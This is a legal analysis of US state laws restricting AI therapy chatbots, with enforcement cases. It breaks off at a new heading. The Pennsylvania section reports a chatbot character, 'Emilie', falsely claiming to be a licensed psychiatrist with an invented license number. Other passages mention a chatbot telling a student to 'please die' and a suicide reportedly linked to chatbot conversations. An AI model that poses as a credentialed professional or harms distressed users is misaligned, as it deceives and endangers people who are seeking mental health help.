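Nevada's law bars public schools, including charter schools, from using AI to perform the mental health duties of a school counselor, psychologist or social worker. These employees can still use AI for scheduling, records and similar tasks. The law also requires the state's Department of Education to write a policy on how they may use AI while providing therapy or counseling to students. The policy must include a method for examining the AI's accuracy and effectiveness. Uses the policy permits are exempt from the law's rules for licensed providers.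 A school psychologist could therefore have more freedom to use AI in therapy than a psychologist in private practice, which is surprising because the law's supporters talked so much about protecting children.

Nevada also requires its Division of Public and Behavioral Health to publish advice for people considering using AI for their mental health. The advice must explain how to find a licensed provider and list free or low-cost help for people in crisis. It must also recommend best practices for using AI, so the state expects some residents to keep using it.

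### How the two laws compare

| Point | Illinois | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not offer an AI therapist | Any person, company or other entity | Companies that operate or provide AI |
| What counts as therapy | Services to diagnose, treat or improve mental or behavioral health | Services to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness or emotional or behavioral disorders |
| Therapist's AI treats clients directly | Forbidden | Forbidden |
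| AI session notes | Allowed, with written consent if the practice records or transcribes the session | Allowed, if the provider checks them |
| AI-drafted treatment plans | Allowed after the therapist's review and approval | Not on the list of permitted tasks |
| AI that detects emotions | Forbidden for therapists | No separate rule |
| Psychiatrists' own use of AI | Outside the limits on licensed professionals | Restricted |
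| Public schools | No separate rule | AI may not do counselors' mental health work |
| Religious counseling | Exempt | No exemption |

The two states' rules for companies would lead to the same result for any product that its maker sells as an AI therapist. The differences matter more to therapists. The Chicago social worker could move to Nevada and keep using AI for scheduling and notes, but would probably have to stop using it to draft treatment plans. A treatment plan is clinical work, unlike anything on Nevada's list of administrative tasks. The social worker could argue that a draft no patient sees is not part of providing care "directly to a patient". That argument might succeed, but a therapist who relied on it would risk discipline from a licensing board.

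Illinois requires a client's consent before AI processes a recording of the session, but its act has no specific rule that the therapist read the resulting notes. Nevada's AB 406 requires the provider to check the notes but does not require the client's permission. A client would probably want both protections. Neither duty would be much of a burden, and each state could easily adopt the other's requirement.

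The two laws differ on religious counseling. Nevada's first reprint exempted faith-based counseling by clergy, and at the Senate hearing Hillman assured a senator that the bill would not restrict religious counseling in any way, but the final text has no such exemption. A pastor who offers prayer and advice is still unlikely to have a problem, since Nevada's law restricts people who present themselves as qualified to provide professional care. But it forbids anyone without a credential to use the title "counselor," so an unlicensed pastor who advertises as one has less protection in Nevada than in Illinois.

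### Who sponsored and supported the bills

Social workers' associations led the efforts to pass both laws. NASW-IL's *HB1806 Passes on the House Floor* calls the Illinois bill the association's own initiative and lists Morgan as its House sponsor and Ram Villivalam as its Senate sponsor. In Nevada, Assemblymembers Jovan Jackson and Hanadi Nadeem sponsored AB 406, and NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada* says the association's Nevada chapter "led the charge". Hillman worked on both bills, as legislative director of the Illinois chapter and executive director of the Nevada chapter. When Titus asked whether other states had similar legislation, Hillman cited the Illinois bill, which had already passed that state's House.

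Hardly any legislator in either state voted no:

| Vote | Date in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois House | April 7 | 105–0 |
| Illinois Senate | May 22 | 56–0 |
| Illinois House, on the Senate's changes | May 30 | 112–0, with one member voting present |
| Nevada Assembly | April 22 | 42–0 |
| Nevada Senate | May 21 | 20–1 |

The Nevada totals come from FastDemocracy's *Makes various changes relating to health* (2025), which does not name the senator who voted no. It was almost certainly Titus, the only one of the 21 senators missing from its list of yes votes. The Assembly later accepted the Senate's amendments, and Governor Joe Lombardo signed the bill.

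At Nevada's Senate hearing, the associations of school superintendents and school boards, the Children's Advocacy Alliance and a licensed clinical social worker spoke for the bill. According to the Nevada Legislature's minutes, nobody testified against it. TechNet, a technology industry group, asked for changes to the definitions, and the sponsors' side accepted them. One change replaced a definition covering anyone who "owns, operates or controls" an AI system with one covering anyone who operates or provides it. That presumably protects investors and parent companies that own a system but do not run it.

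Supporters told the committee about Sewell Setzer's death, a Google chatbot that told a student to "please die", and a Belgian man who reportedly killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. None of the three cases involved a therapy app. Jackson and Hillman assured the committee that people could still use chatbots as friends or companions.

The committee's chair, Angela Taylor, raised a better objection than any opponent did. She agreed that a human was currently the best choice but asked what would happen if AI became much more helpful in six months. Nevada's legislature holds regular sessions only every two years, so residents might have to wait another year and a half for a treatment that worked. Jackson answered that AI might also get worse, and that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, still made mistakes after almost 15 years, but Siri is a poor guide to how quickly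 newer AI systems improve.

Tom Clark, of the school boards' association, suggested that the law could permit a particular AI system once a national association or federal agency had recommended it as safe. The final law has no such provision. The only way it offers to test AI in therapy is the Department of Education's policy for schools.

The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* similarly objects that the law could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective treatment. It also says that legislators first presented AB 406 as a narrow ban on AI counseling in public schools. Both chambers sent the bill to their education committees, which may have given that impression. But the original version already restricted AI companies and licensed providers.

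The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers rejected the idea that AI could make up for the shortage of therapists. Hillman called the idea "a dangerous myth" and argued that therapy requires human connection, trust and accountability. That may be a good reason to prefer a human therapist, but it does not help someone who cannot get one. In its release, the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation also says the act will protect the jobs of the state's behavioral health providers. Supporters of licensing laws do not always state this benefit so openly.

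## How do the five laws passed in 2026 differ?

The laws in Maine, Vermont and Rhode Island forbid companies to offer the public an AI therapist. For companies, the laws in Tennessee and Colorado restrict only what they may claim about their AI. Colorado's law, as enacted, also bars therapists from delivering therapy through an AI working alone, but that rule doesn't cover companies. Going by the statutes, five states have practice bans: Nevada, Illinois, Maine, Vermont and Rhode Island. Lists of these bans usually include Colorado as a sixth.

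The three new practice bans take their main sentence from Illinois's law, under which nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each state changed some of the surrounding wording, and a few of those changes could determine whether an ordinary anxiety app is legal.

### Tennessee's ban on claims

The main provision of Tennessee's SB 1580, quoted by LexBlog, bars anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system from advertising or representing to the public that it "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional." Existing Tennessee law defines "qualified mental health professional," according to Healthcare Law Insights. The definition of AI covers systems that can perform functions "generally associated with human intelligence," which is broad enough to include any modern chatbot.

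Tennessee's law is a representation ban because it prohibits certain claims about a chatbot. A company could offer a chatbot that takes users through twelve weeks of cognitive behavioral therapy and still comply, as long as it never presented the chatbot as a qualified professional or as able to do a professional's job. In Illinois, the same company would be breaking the law however it advertised the chatbot. A company that advertised a "licensed AI psychologist" would violate the Tennessee law even if the product only recommended podcasts.

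Tennessee's law is less clear about chatbots that make the claim themselves. The Tennessee Department of Health's caption for the law describes developing or deploying an AI system "that advertises or represents" that it can act as a professional. Under that wording, a company might be liable for releasing a chatbot that tells users it is a licensed counselor. But the enacted text applies only if the person who develops or deploys the system does the advertising or representing. If the model made up the credential, the company could argue that it never made the claim, and the state could answer that a company addresses the public through its product. Nevada's law covers this case directly by making a company responsible for statements it knowingly causes or programs its system to make.

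Tennessee's one-sentence ban has no exceptions for self-help or religious counseling. Such exceptions are hardly necessary, since a meditation app or a pastor can easily avoid claiming to be a mental health professional. The ban also doesn't limit how therapists use AI with their clients. It is enforced through consumer protection law, including private lawsuits.

Idaho enacted a similar representation ban the same week as Tennessee, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. The usual lists of seven states omit Idaho, Nebraska and California.

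### Colorado's rules on wording

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) has one set of rules for people who may lawfully provide psychotherapy and another for everyone. Under the general rules, a person may not use "any term, letter, or phrase" in an AI system's "advertising, interface, or outputs" in a way that:

- implies that a licensed, registered or certified therapist provides or endorses the output, or that the output is equivalent to such a therapist's services
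- represents that the system provides psychotherapy
- would lead a reasonable user to believe that their data has privacy protections comparable to therapist–client confidentiality

This is broader than Tennessee's law because the word "outputs" covers what the chatbot tells users in conversation. "Letter" presumably refers to credentials, such as a PhD after a character's name. The third rule addresses one of the deceptions alleged in the Consumer Federation of America's 2025 complaint.

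None of these rules forbids a company from providing therapy through AI, though an earlier version of the bill apparently did. BillTrack50 (2026), a bill-tracking service, summarized the version awaiting a House floor debate in March as making it illegal for any entity to offer psychotherapy to the public unless a regulated professional provided it. The final act has no such clause. If the summary is accurate, legislators considered an Illinois-style ban and dropped it, so a court would be reluctant to interpret the act as including one.

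Public descriptions of the law do not reflect this change. Becker's Behavioral Health wrote that the law "prohibits AI therapy chatbots". Representative Gretchen Rydin, one of the sponsors, said in a statement published by Digital Health Insights (2026) that the law requires a licensed human to administer all psychotherapy. Her statement fairly describes the rules for therapists. Colorado could still try to use its older licensing law against a company whose chatbot counsels people, but HB26-1195 does not make that case any easier.

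The act exempts many kinds of wellness tools, including those for self-help, coaching, journaling, mood monitoring and "safety planning". To qualify, a tool must not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and must clearly disclose that it is not a substitute for clinical care. The act also exempts professional training, as well as research under an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of studies on people.

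The wellness exemption is oddly broad. It exempts a qualifying app from the whole section, apparently including the rule on false promises of confidentiality. The app's maker would still have to obey general consumer protection law, under which such promises are risky.

In Colorado, breaking the act's wording rules is an unfair or deceptive trade practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, according to the General Assembly's official summary, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026). Therapists who break the rules that apply to them face discipline from a licensing board.

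### Maine's version of the Illinois ban

Maine has a practice ban for the public and a set of rules for therapists. The sponsor, Representative Amy Kuhn, told a committee that it could proceed with one part, both or neither (Kuhn, in *Testimony of Representative Amy D. Kuhn introducing LD 2082*, 2026). Legislators passed both, adding one section to the title on trade and seven to the title on professions, according to the Maine Legislature's record.

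Law firms summarize the ban slightly differently. Morrison Foerster describes a rule against providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public, "including through Internet-based AI", unless a licensed professional provides it. Orrick's *Maine*, a page from a tracker of state AI laws, describes a rule only against advertising or offering therapy through such an AI system. Only Morrison Foerster's reading extends the ban to an unlicensed human who sees clients in an office. Orrick's reading might also exclude a chatbot that runs entirely on a user's phone. Both readings have the same result for the typical app, which depends on a company's servers.

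Kuhn, the sponsor, said the ban was aimed at "AI therapy apps" like those found in app stores. Her first example was Ash, whose maker called it "an AI built for mental health and emotional support". That description doesn't mention therapy, so she evidently thought an app could offer therapy without using the word. A release from the Maine House Democrats, *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*, went further, saying the measure would keep chatbots "such as ChatGPT" from replacing therapists. That is harder to achieve with a ban on offering therapy, because OpenAI offers ChatGPT for general use.

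The bill's first draft used definitions like those in Illinois, but a committee amendment later replaced that draft. Some Illinois definitions may therefore not have carried over, including the one that counts services to "improve" mental health as therapy. Orrick lists exceptions for approved research and for AI that certain federal authorities have authorized.

Maine enforces the ban through its Unfair Trade Practices Act. The Maine Legislature had already made it an unfair trade practice to work as a psychologist without a license. The Legislature's *Fiscal Note* on the bill predicted a "minimal number" of new civil suits.

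### Vermont's two-part definition

Vermont's ban, Act 156, began as bill H.816. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) forbids "a corporation or entity" to provide, advertise or otherwise offer mental health services to the public, including through AI, unless a mental health professional provides them. Illinois's ban also covers an "individual", a word Vermont leaves out, so a programmer who released a therapy chatbot without forming a company would seem to be outside Vermont's ban.

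The act defines mental health services as those that "diagnose, treat, or address" a person's mental or behavioral health "through therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions". "Address" is at least as broad as Illinois's "improve", but the "and" may narrow the ban a great deal by requiring both communications and decisions. A therapeutic decision is "the final clinical determination" about a diagnosis, or about choosing, changing or ending treatment. A chatbot that comforts someone after a panic attack arguably makes no such decision, so the ban might not cover it.

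A court could read the "and" loosely, because the act's stated purpose is to protect people from psychological harm, "including death by suicide", and supportive conversation can cause such harm without any diagnosis. But a purpose clause is weak evidence against such a detailed definition, so the company probably has the better argument.

Vermont also defines therapeutic communication differently from Illinois. The Illinois definition covers only interactions in a clinical or professional setting. Vermont dropped that limit, so a conversation at home can count. But Vermont lists "clinical support" as an example where Illinois lists "emotional support", which gives companies another argument that the law doesn't cover their products.

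The definition of a mental health professional is unusually broad. It includes physicians, psychologists, social workers, peer support providers, unlicensed psychotherapists who appear on a state roster, and "any other professional who provides mental health services." The definition therefore separates humans from software more than it separates licensed people from unlicensed ones.

Vermont's act exempts research approved by an institutional review board or privacy board. It has no general exemption for self-help or religious counseling, although an earlier draft in the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) excluded religious counseling. A company that violates the ban also violates the state's Consumer Protection Act, so the attorney general or a private person can sue.

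### The word Rhode Island left out

Rhode Island's law is the closest to Illinois's. The main prohibition in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) repeats the Illinois prohibition almost word for word. It covers any "individual, corporation, or entity" and mentions "Internet-based artificial intelligence". The exemptions for religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials are also nearly the same, but Rhode Island adds recovery from gambling to the definition of peer support.

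Rhode Island defines therapy as services to "diagnose or treat" a person's mental or behavioral health, omitting the word "improve" that appears in Illinois's definition. A company whose app claims only to make people calmer or happier therefore has a better defense in Rhode Island than in Illinois.

Rhode Island also left out the Illinois act's strange exception for physicians. Its law defines a licensed professional as anyone with a state license, credential or certification to provide therapy. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) interprets this to include psychiatrists.

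Rhode Island's executive office of health and human services can investigate violations and write regulations, but the act attaches penalties only to breaches of confidentiality. Orrick's *Rhode Island* suggests that other violations could probably lead to a court order or the loss of a license, though only a court order would affect a software company. The act took effect when it passed, on June 22 according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026), so the January 2027 date in some lists is wrong.

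### Products with federal approval

The four longer laws of 2026 all contain some provision for AI systems that a federal agency has approved, but Nevada and Illinois do not exempt such systems.

Rhode Island has the simplest exception. Its act does not apply to any AI tool that the FDA, or another federal agency responsible for approving AI for health care, has "reviewed and cleared for use". A company could apparently sell an FDA-cleared AI therapist there with no human involved. Maine's exception covers AI that the federal Department of Health and Human Services or the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services has authorized. The FDA is part of that department, so FDA authorization presumably counts.

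Vermont's law lets professionals use software that the FDA has authorized, cleared or approved if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends it. A company could not rely on this provision to sell such software directly to the public.

Colorado's exemption may be almost useless for treatments. It covers technology that the FDA has approved or granted "enforcement discretion" for a use that includes behavioral health interventions. But the technology must also not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, so an FDA-cleared app for treating depression would not qualify. Perhaps legislators copied this condition from the neighboring exemption for wellness tools without noticing the problem. The effect is small, because a company that loses the exemption only has to follow the rules on wording.

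Unlike the Illinois and Nevada laws, these exceptions give companies a reason to seek federal review. The strength of that incentive depends on how often the FDA authorizes such products.

### What therapists may do with AI

All four longer laws let therapists use AI for office work and notes. They differ most on whether a therapist's AI may talk to a client.

| State | AI talks to a client as part of therapy | AI drafts a treatment plan | AI records or transcribes a session |
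|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Maine | Forbidden | Allowed with the therapist's review and approval | Written notice and consent |
| Colorado | Allowed only while the therapist takes part live | Allowed with the therapist's review and approval | Written notice and consent |
| Vermont | Probably allowed with the professional's review and approval | Allowed with the professional's review and approval | No specific consent rule |
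| Rhode Island | Allowed with an established relationship and consent | The therapist must determine the plan | Consent, at least for companion-type AI |

Maine follows Illinois on direct conversation between AI and clients. Colorado forbids such conversation only "without synchronous, real-time interaction" among the therapist, the AI and the client, and specifies that reviewing a conversation afterward doesn't count. A Denver therapist could have a chatbot play a client's boss during a session so the client can practice a difficult conversation, but leaving the client alone with the chatbot overnight would be illegal unless the chatbot qualified as a wellness tool. That exemption could matter a lot because it lets therapists recommend apps for "therapeutic homework" that don't diagnose or treat disorders.

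Rhode Island goes further by letting the AI interact with a client if the therapist has agreed to diagnose and treat that client and the client consents. The therapist must exercise "reasonable therapeutic oversight" but doesn't have to be present, and isn't responsible for "vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs." Colorado similarly protects therapists from liability for defects that are the developer's fault, though they must review what the AI produces for them. In Illinois, by contrast, therapists are fully responsible for their AI's outputs.

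Rhode Island's consent rule is badly drafted. Read literally, it applies when a session is recorded or transcribed and the AI is a companion or is "designed to simulate emotional attachment, bonding, or dependency", so it doesn't cover an ordinary note-taking tool. The General Assembly's account of the law also mentions consent for "AI companion models". But the act elsewhere allows therapists to use AI "only to the extent" that they meet this rule, which could mean that they need consent for every tool, or even that tools outside the rule are banned. The second reading would make little sense, since the act expressly permits AI to help with scheduling and notes. A cautious therapist would get written consent before recording anything.

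Maine and Colorado give clients more protection than Illinois does. In Maine, the written notice for a recorded session must also cover how the system collects and processes data. Colorado therapists may not turn away a client for refusing to let AI record a session. They must also give new clients written information about what the law forbids therapists to do with AI.

Of the five laws, only Rhode Island's has a rule about chatbots that clients use on their own. If a client mentions using one, the therapist may discuss it and offer guidance. The act also makes the therapist responsible for monitoring the client's safety and for discussing the software's risks. This seems sensible because many people already use chatbots this way, but it's unclear how a therapist is supposed to monitor conversations that happen at home.

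Vermont's rules for therapists are the loosest and the least finished. Professionals may use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law if they review and approve any mental health services. The act doesn't specify whether they must do so before the client sees the AI's output. It also makes "the prohibited use of artificial intelligence" unprofessional conduct, but the section it refers to prohibits only corporations and entities from doing anything. To discipline a professional under this provision, a licensing board would have to treat the section's conditions on professionals as implied prohibitions. Vermont's AI advisory council must report by January 15, 2027, on how the state should regulate professionals' use of AI, so legislators may fix these problems soon.

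None of the four laws includes Illinois's ban on letting AI detect emotions or mental states. Orrick's summary of the Rhode Island law lists that ban, but the enacted text does not contain it. Therapists in these states therefore have more freedom than those in Illinois to use software that flags a client who sounds suicidal.

### An app sold as "AI support for anxiety"

Suppose a software company with no clinicians sells an app as "AI support for anxiety". Users type about their worries, and the chatbot reassures them and leads them through breathing exercises. The company never mentions therapy, and it tells users clearly that the app is not a substitute for clinical care. The app has no federal approval. The company later adds a feature that asks users about their symptoms, sets a four-week plan of exposure exercises and adjusts the plan as they report back.

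| State | Basic app | App with the exposure plan | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Legal | Legal | High |
| Colorado | Legal | Probably legal | High for the basic app, moderate with the plan |
| Maine | Probably illegal | Very likely illegal | Moderate |
| Vermont | Probably legal | Probably illegal | Low |
| Rhode Island | Close, perhaps legal | Probably illegal | Low for the basic app, moderate with the plan |

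In Tennessee, the company has not claimed that its chatbot is a qualified professional or can act as one, and adding a treatment plan doesn't change that. The main risk is that the chatbot might tell a user it is a therapist.

The basic app fits Colorado's wellness exemption well. If the app includes the exposure plan, the company may be treating a disorder and so lose the exemption, but it would violate the law only if it also broke one of the three rules on wording. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that selling a treatment plan for anxiety represents that the AI provides psychotherapy, though the company's disclaimer and its silence about therapy would help the defense.

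Maine's law poses the greatest legal risk of the five to the basic app. The app's advertising is very close to that of Ash, which Kuhn, a sponsor of the bill, used to explain the ban's purpose. However, a sponsor's testimony does not bind a court, and Kuhn was describing the bill before its final amendment. The company would argue that emotional support is not therapy, but that argument would be very weak if the app included the exposure plan.

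In Vermont, the basic app communicates with people about their anxiety but makes no obvious decision about treatment. The state could argue that choosing a breathing exercise is a treatment decision, though that argument seems weak. With the exposure plan, however, the AI selects and modifies a recognized treatment, and its choices are final because no human reviews them. The company could still dispute that these choices are "clinical", and no court has yet interpreted the term in this act.

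Rhode Island's case would depend on the word "treat". Anxiety can mean an ordinary feeling or a group of disorders, and the company would say that its app helps with the feeling. It could also claim the exemption for self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", if a chatbot counts as self-help material. The state would respond that people with anxiety disorders are an obvious market for the app. Illinois could argue more easily that the app improves users' mental health, but Rhode Island would have to show treatment. A four-week exposure plan based on a user's symptoms would probably be enough.

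## Which products are covered, and how are the bans enforced?

Illinois's ban clearly covers an app sold as an AI therapist and clearly does not cover a library of recorded meditations. Most products that people use for their mental health fall between these two, and no known ruling or official guidance explains how the ban applies to them. As of early December 2026, no state is known to have fined anyone under its ban. States have taken more action under older laws. Most notably, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

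### Four products under the Illinois ban

The Illinois act reserves therapy for licensed professionals and defines it as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. The words "provided to" suggest that a service's purpose matters more than its effect. For example, a bowling league might greatly help a member's depression, but it is not therapy because it isn't run for that purpose.

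Suppose a widower in Peoria asks ChatGPT how to get through his first Thanksgiving alone, and it sympathizes and suggests ways to plan the day. OpenAI's best argument is that it provides a tool for any subject, and that the widower alone chose to use it for grief. That argument is probably correct. Shastri (2025) also found, in the Associated Press report *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, that many of the state laws don't cover generic chatbots.

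But the Illinois act has no exemption for general-purpose chatbots. The state could argue that OpenAI knows many people talk to ChatGPT about their grief and trains it to respond well to them, so the company offers it partly to improve their mental health. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, because it would put a company at greater legal risk the better it prepared its chatbot for distressed users.

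The answer would change if OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as help with grief. It might also change if the widower asked for weekly therapy sessions and ChatGPT agreed, because the act forbids providing therapy as well as advertising it. The act's text leaves unclear whether a company "provides" therapy when a user gets it from a product built for something else. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* describes a private lawsuit that raises a similar question, alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. A ruling in that case would not bind Illinois courts, but it would be one of the few a judge could consult.

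The "Psychologist" character on Character.AI is a harder case. Its name is a protected title, but its disclaimer tells users to treat everything it says as fiction. The company could argue that the character only depicts therapy, as a hospital drama depicts surgery. The comparison is weak because the drama's viewers don't receive surgery, whereas a user who describes real panic attacks to "Psychologist" gets advice about them. The state would have a better case than against ChatGPT, but it would still have to show that the company provides the character to improve people's mental health and not to entertain them.

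It is also unclear who is offering the service. An anonymous user may have written the character, while the company hosts it and runs the model that generates its replies. The act applies to individuals as well as companies, so a teenager who made a therapist character for fun could in theory be fined, though the state would presumably pursue the company.

The third product is a therapy app that now calls itself a "self-care" app but still leads depressed users through the same exercises. Its maker has stopped advertising therapy but may still be providing it. The maker's best defense is the act's exemption for self-help materials that do not "purport to offer" therapy. That defense depends on whether a chatbot counts as "materials", a word that fits a workbook better than software that responds to each user. If a chatbot counts, the new label could make the app legal without any change to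 the software; otherwise, the app is probably illegal whatever its maker calls it.

The act defines therapy to include services that improve mental health, so an app that promises to improve its users' mental health arguably "purports" to offer therapy even if it never uses the word "therapy". The term "self-care" is vague enough to avoid this problem.

A meditation app with recorded sessions and a breathing timer is the easiest of the four. It is ordinary self-help material, and the bill's House sponsor said calming apps would stay available. Its maker could still get into trouble by advertising it as a treatment for anxiety disorders, since that would be purporting to offer therapy. If the maker added a chatbot that asked users why they couldn't relax and worked through the answer with them, the app would be in much the same position as the self-care app.

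### Earkick changed its wording and Ash left Illinois

Marketing language matters so much partly because it is the easiest evidence to get. An investigator can read an app store listing but usually can't see users' conversations with the chatbot. Advertising therapy without a licensed professional is also a violation in itself, and it is good evidence of the service's intended purpose.

Earkick, a mental health app whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, has changed how it describes the chatbot at least twice. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, told Shastri that the company at first avoided calling the panda a therapist. Users then began using the word in reviews, and Earkick adopted it so the app would show up in searches. In late September 2025, several weeks after the Illinois ban took effect, the company dropped therapy and medical terms again. Its website had called the panda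 "Your empathetic AI counselor, equipped to support your mental health journey," and changed this to "chatbot for self care."

The old description was risky in Illinois because "counselor" is part of the title of two licensed professions there, and supporting someone's mental health is very close to improving it. The new description avoids both problems, though Shastri mentions no change in what the panda does. Stephan also said "we're not diagnosing", but the act covers much more than diagnosis.

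Some of Earkick's safety features could count against it. Users can set up a "panic button" that calls someone they trust, and the chatbot encourages them to find a therapist if their mental health gets worse. A regulator could argue that an app that detects when its users are getting worse is plainly meant for their mental health. Stephan called the Illinois law "very muddy" and kept the app available in the state.

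Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, instead blocked users in Illinois. People there who downloaded Ash saw a message urging them to email their legislators. According to the message, "misguided legislation" had shut out Ash, while the unregulated chatbots that legislators had meant to restrain were still "free to cause harm."

Slingshot has a point, since a person who can't use Ash can ask ChatGPT the same question, probably legally. That person is worse off only if Ash is the safer product, and Slingshot has an obvious interest in whether people think it is. Slingshot also couldn't change its wording as easily as Earkick could, because it had described Ash as built for mental health.

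The two companies' decisions show a weakness in the ban. A company that openly offers mental health support has the most reason to leave the state, while one that describes a similar product vaguely can argue for staying. Vague descriptions may also leave users knowing less about what an app is for. Mario Treto Jr., who heads Illinois's licensing department, told Shastri that the goal was to make sure only licensed therapists do therapy, but changing a product's label does little on its own to achieve that.

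Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI is known to have commented publicly on the therapy bans. Both can say they don't offer therapy, so they may see little to gain from discussing laws about it.

### From complaint to fine in Illinois

An Illinois case could start with a complaint from a user, a relative or a therapist who has seen an advertisement. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* describes the process as complaint-driven. But the act lets the licensing department investigate any "actual, alleged, or suspected violation", so the department doesn't have to wait for a complaint.

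The department would then need evidence of a violation. Screenshots of the website might be enough if the company advertises an "AI therapist". For a self-care app, investigators would probably have to use the product and save the conversations. The act does not list the records that the department can demand from a company, so the department would have to rely on its powers under other laws.

Before imposing a fine, the department must hold a hearing under the statute that governs its other professional cases. At the hearing, a company could argue that its chatbot is self-help material or that it never offered the product in Illinois.

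If the department finds a violation, it issues an order that sets the fine, and the company has 60 days to pay. The order has the force of a court judgment, so the state can collect the fine from the company's bank accounts or other property without suing first.

IDFPR, the licensing department, announced in August 2025 that all confirmed violations would result in a fine. The act supports this, since it says a violator "shall pay" a penalty. But the act sets no minimum, so the department could charge a token amount to a small company that corrected its website right away.

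The enforcement section of the Illinois act provides only for fines. It doesn't mention orders to stop, so a company could in principle pay and keep operating, at the risk of further fines, unless the state used another law to shut the service down. The act also gives users no right to sue, so someone harmed by an AI therapist in Illinois would have to rely on product liability or consumer law. Tennessee and Vermont allow private lawsuits over violations of their bans.

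### No known penalties so far

No fine or warning letter is publicly known under any of the seven laws on Ruder's November 2026 list. There may still have been some, since state agencies can resolve complaints quietly and a small settlement in Vermont or Nevada could easily go unnoticed.

Official guidance also seems scarce. IDFPR summarized Illinois's ban in a news release when the governor signed it, but the department is not known to have explained what separates therapy from self-help. That explanation would have helped both Earkick and Slingshot.

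Five of the seven laws took effect only in the summer of 2026, so it is not surprising that no cases are known in those states. The lack of cases is more noticeable in Illinois and Nevada, whose bans had been in force for well over a year. The Illinois department may have lost its most obvious target when Ash left the state. For most of the remaining apps, it is unclear whether the ban applies, and a defeat in the first case would show every other company how to avoid it. Or the department may have unannounced investigations under way.

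### Pennsylvania's suit over "Emilie"

Pennsylvania has no ban on AI therapists, but a lawsuit there is the clearest test so far of whether a chatbot can break a licensing law. On May 1, 2026, the state's medical board sued Character Technologies in Commonwealth Court for practicing medicine without a license. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration called the suit the first enforcement action of its kind announced by a US governor.

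The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account with a government email address, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. The investigator chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

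The investigator told Emilie about feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether the investigator wanted to book an assessment. When the investigator asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and to have practiced for seven years. It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a license number that the state says is not valid.

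Character Technologies answers that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that someone who has been told an interaction is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

This defense would be stronger against a claim of fraud or negligence, where reliance often matters. The Medical Practice Act forbids people to practice or offer to practice medicine without a license, and the state doesn't have to show that anyone was injured. The company's point about fiction is stronger, since an actor who plays a doctor is not practicing medicine, and "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a role-play. But giving an invented license number in answer to a direct question goes further than a role-play needs to. The National Law Review describes the broader issue as whether an AI character can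 cross from role-play into conduct that the state regulates as medicine.

A New York bill that passed the state Senate on May 26, 2026, would not let chatbot operators escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine, Dechert reports.

Even a win for Pennsylvania would not settle how states can act against other chatbot characters. Emilie claimed to be a psychiatrist, and psychiatrists are physicians, so the medical board could act. A character that claimed to be a counselor would raise questions under different licensing rules. One that claimed no profession but spent an hour talking a user through depression would be even harder to act against. The Illinois ban could cover that character if the state showed that the company was offering therapy.

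The state asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the conduct while the case continues. According to Lopopolo, the case was later delayed, and the company's response was due by September 1. No ruling is known as of early December.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows a company to reorganize or sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer.

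Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers. Pennsylvania's request for an injunction probably qualifies. A sale could cause more difficulty, because an order against Character Technologies might not bind the buyer, and the state might have to add the buyer to the case.

Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of state attorneys general sent the court a list of conditions for any sale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they want the buyer to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys, and to adopt safeguards for users in crisis. The attorneys general said their investigations had found possible violations involving chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, and that they had tried to agree on terms with the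 company before it filed.

This could do more about fake therapists than any of the bans has so far. A buyer that accepted the condition would have to remove such characters for users everywhere, and nobody would need to prove that a conversation was therapy. But the October filing only put the court and the parties on notice and did not formally object to a sale.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC has since won the auction for Character.ai with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The announcement says the buyer is committed to high safety and privacy standards but doesn't mention therapist characters. The court is due to hear the matter on December 7 and 8, and the company expects the sale to close around the end of the month.

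### Texas and the other states that used older laws

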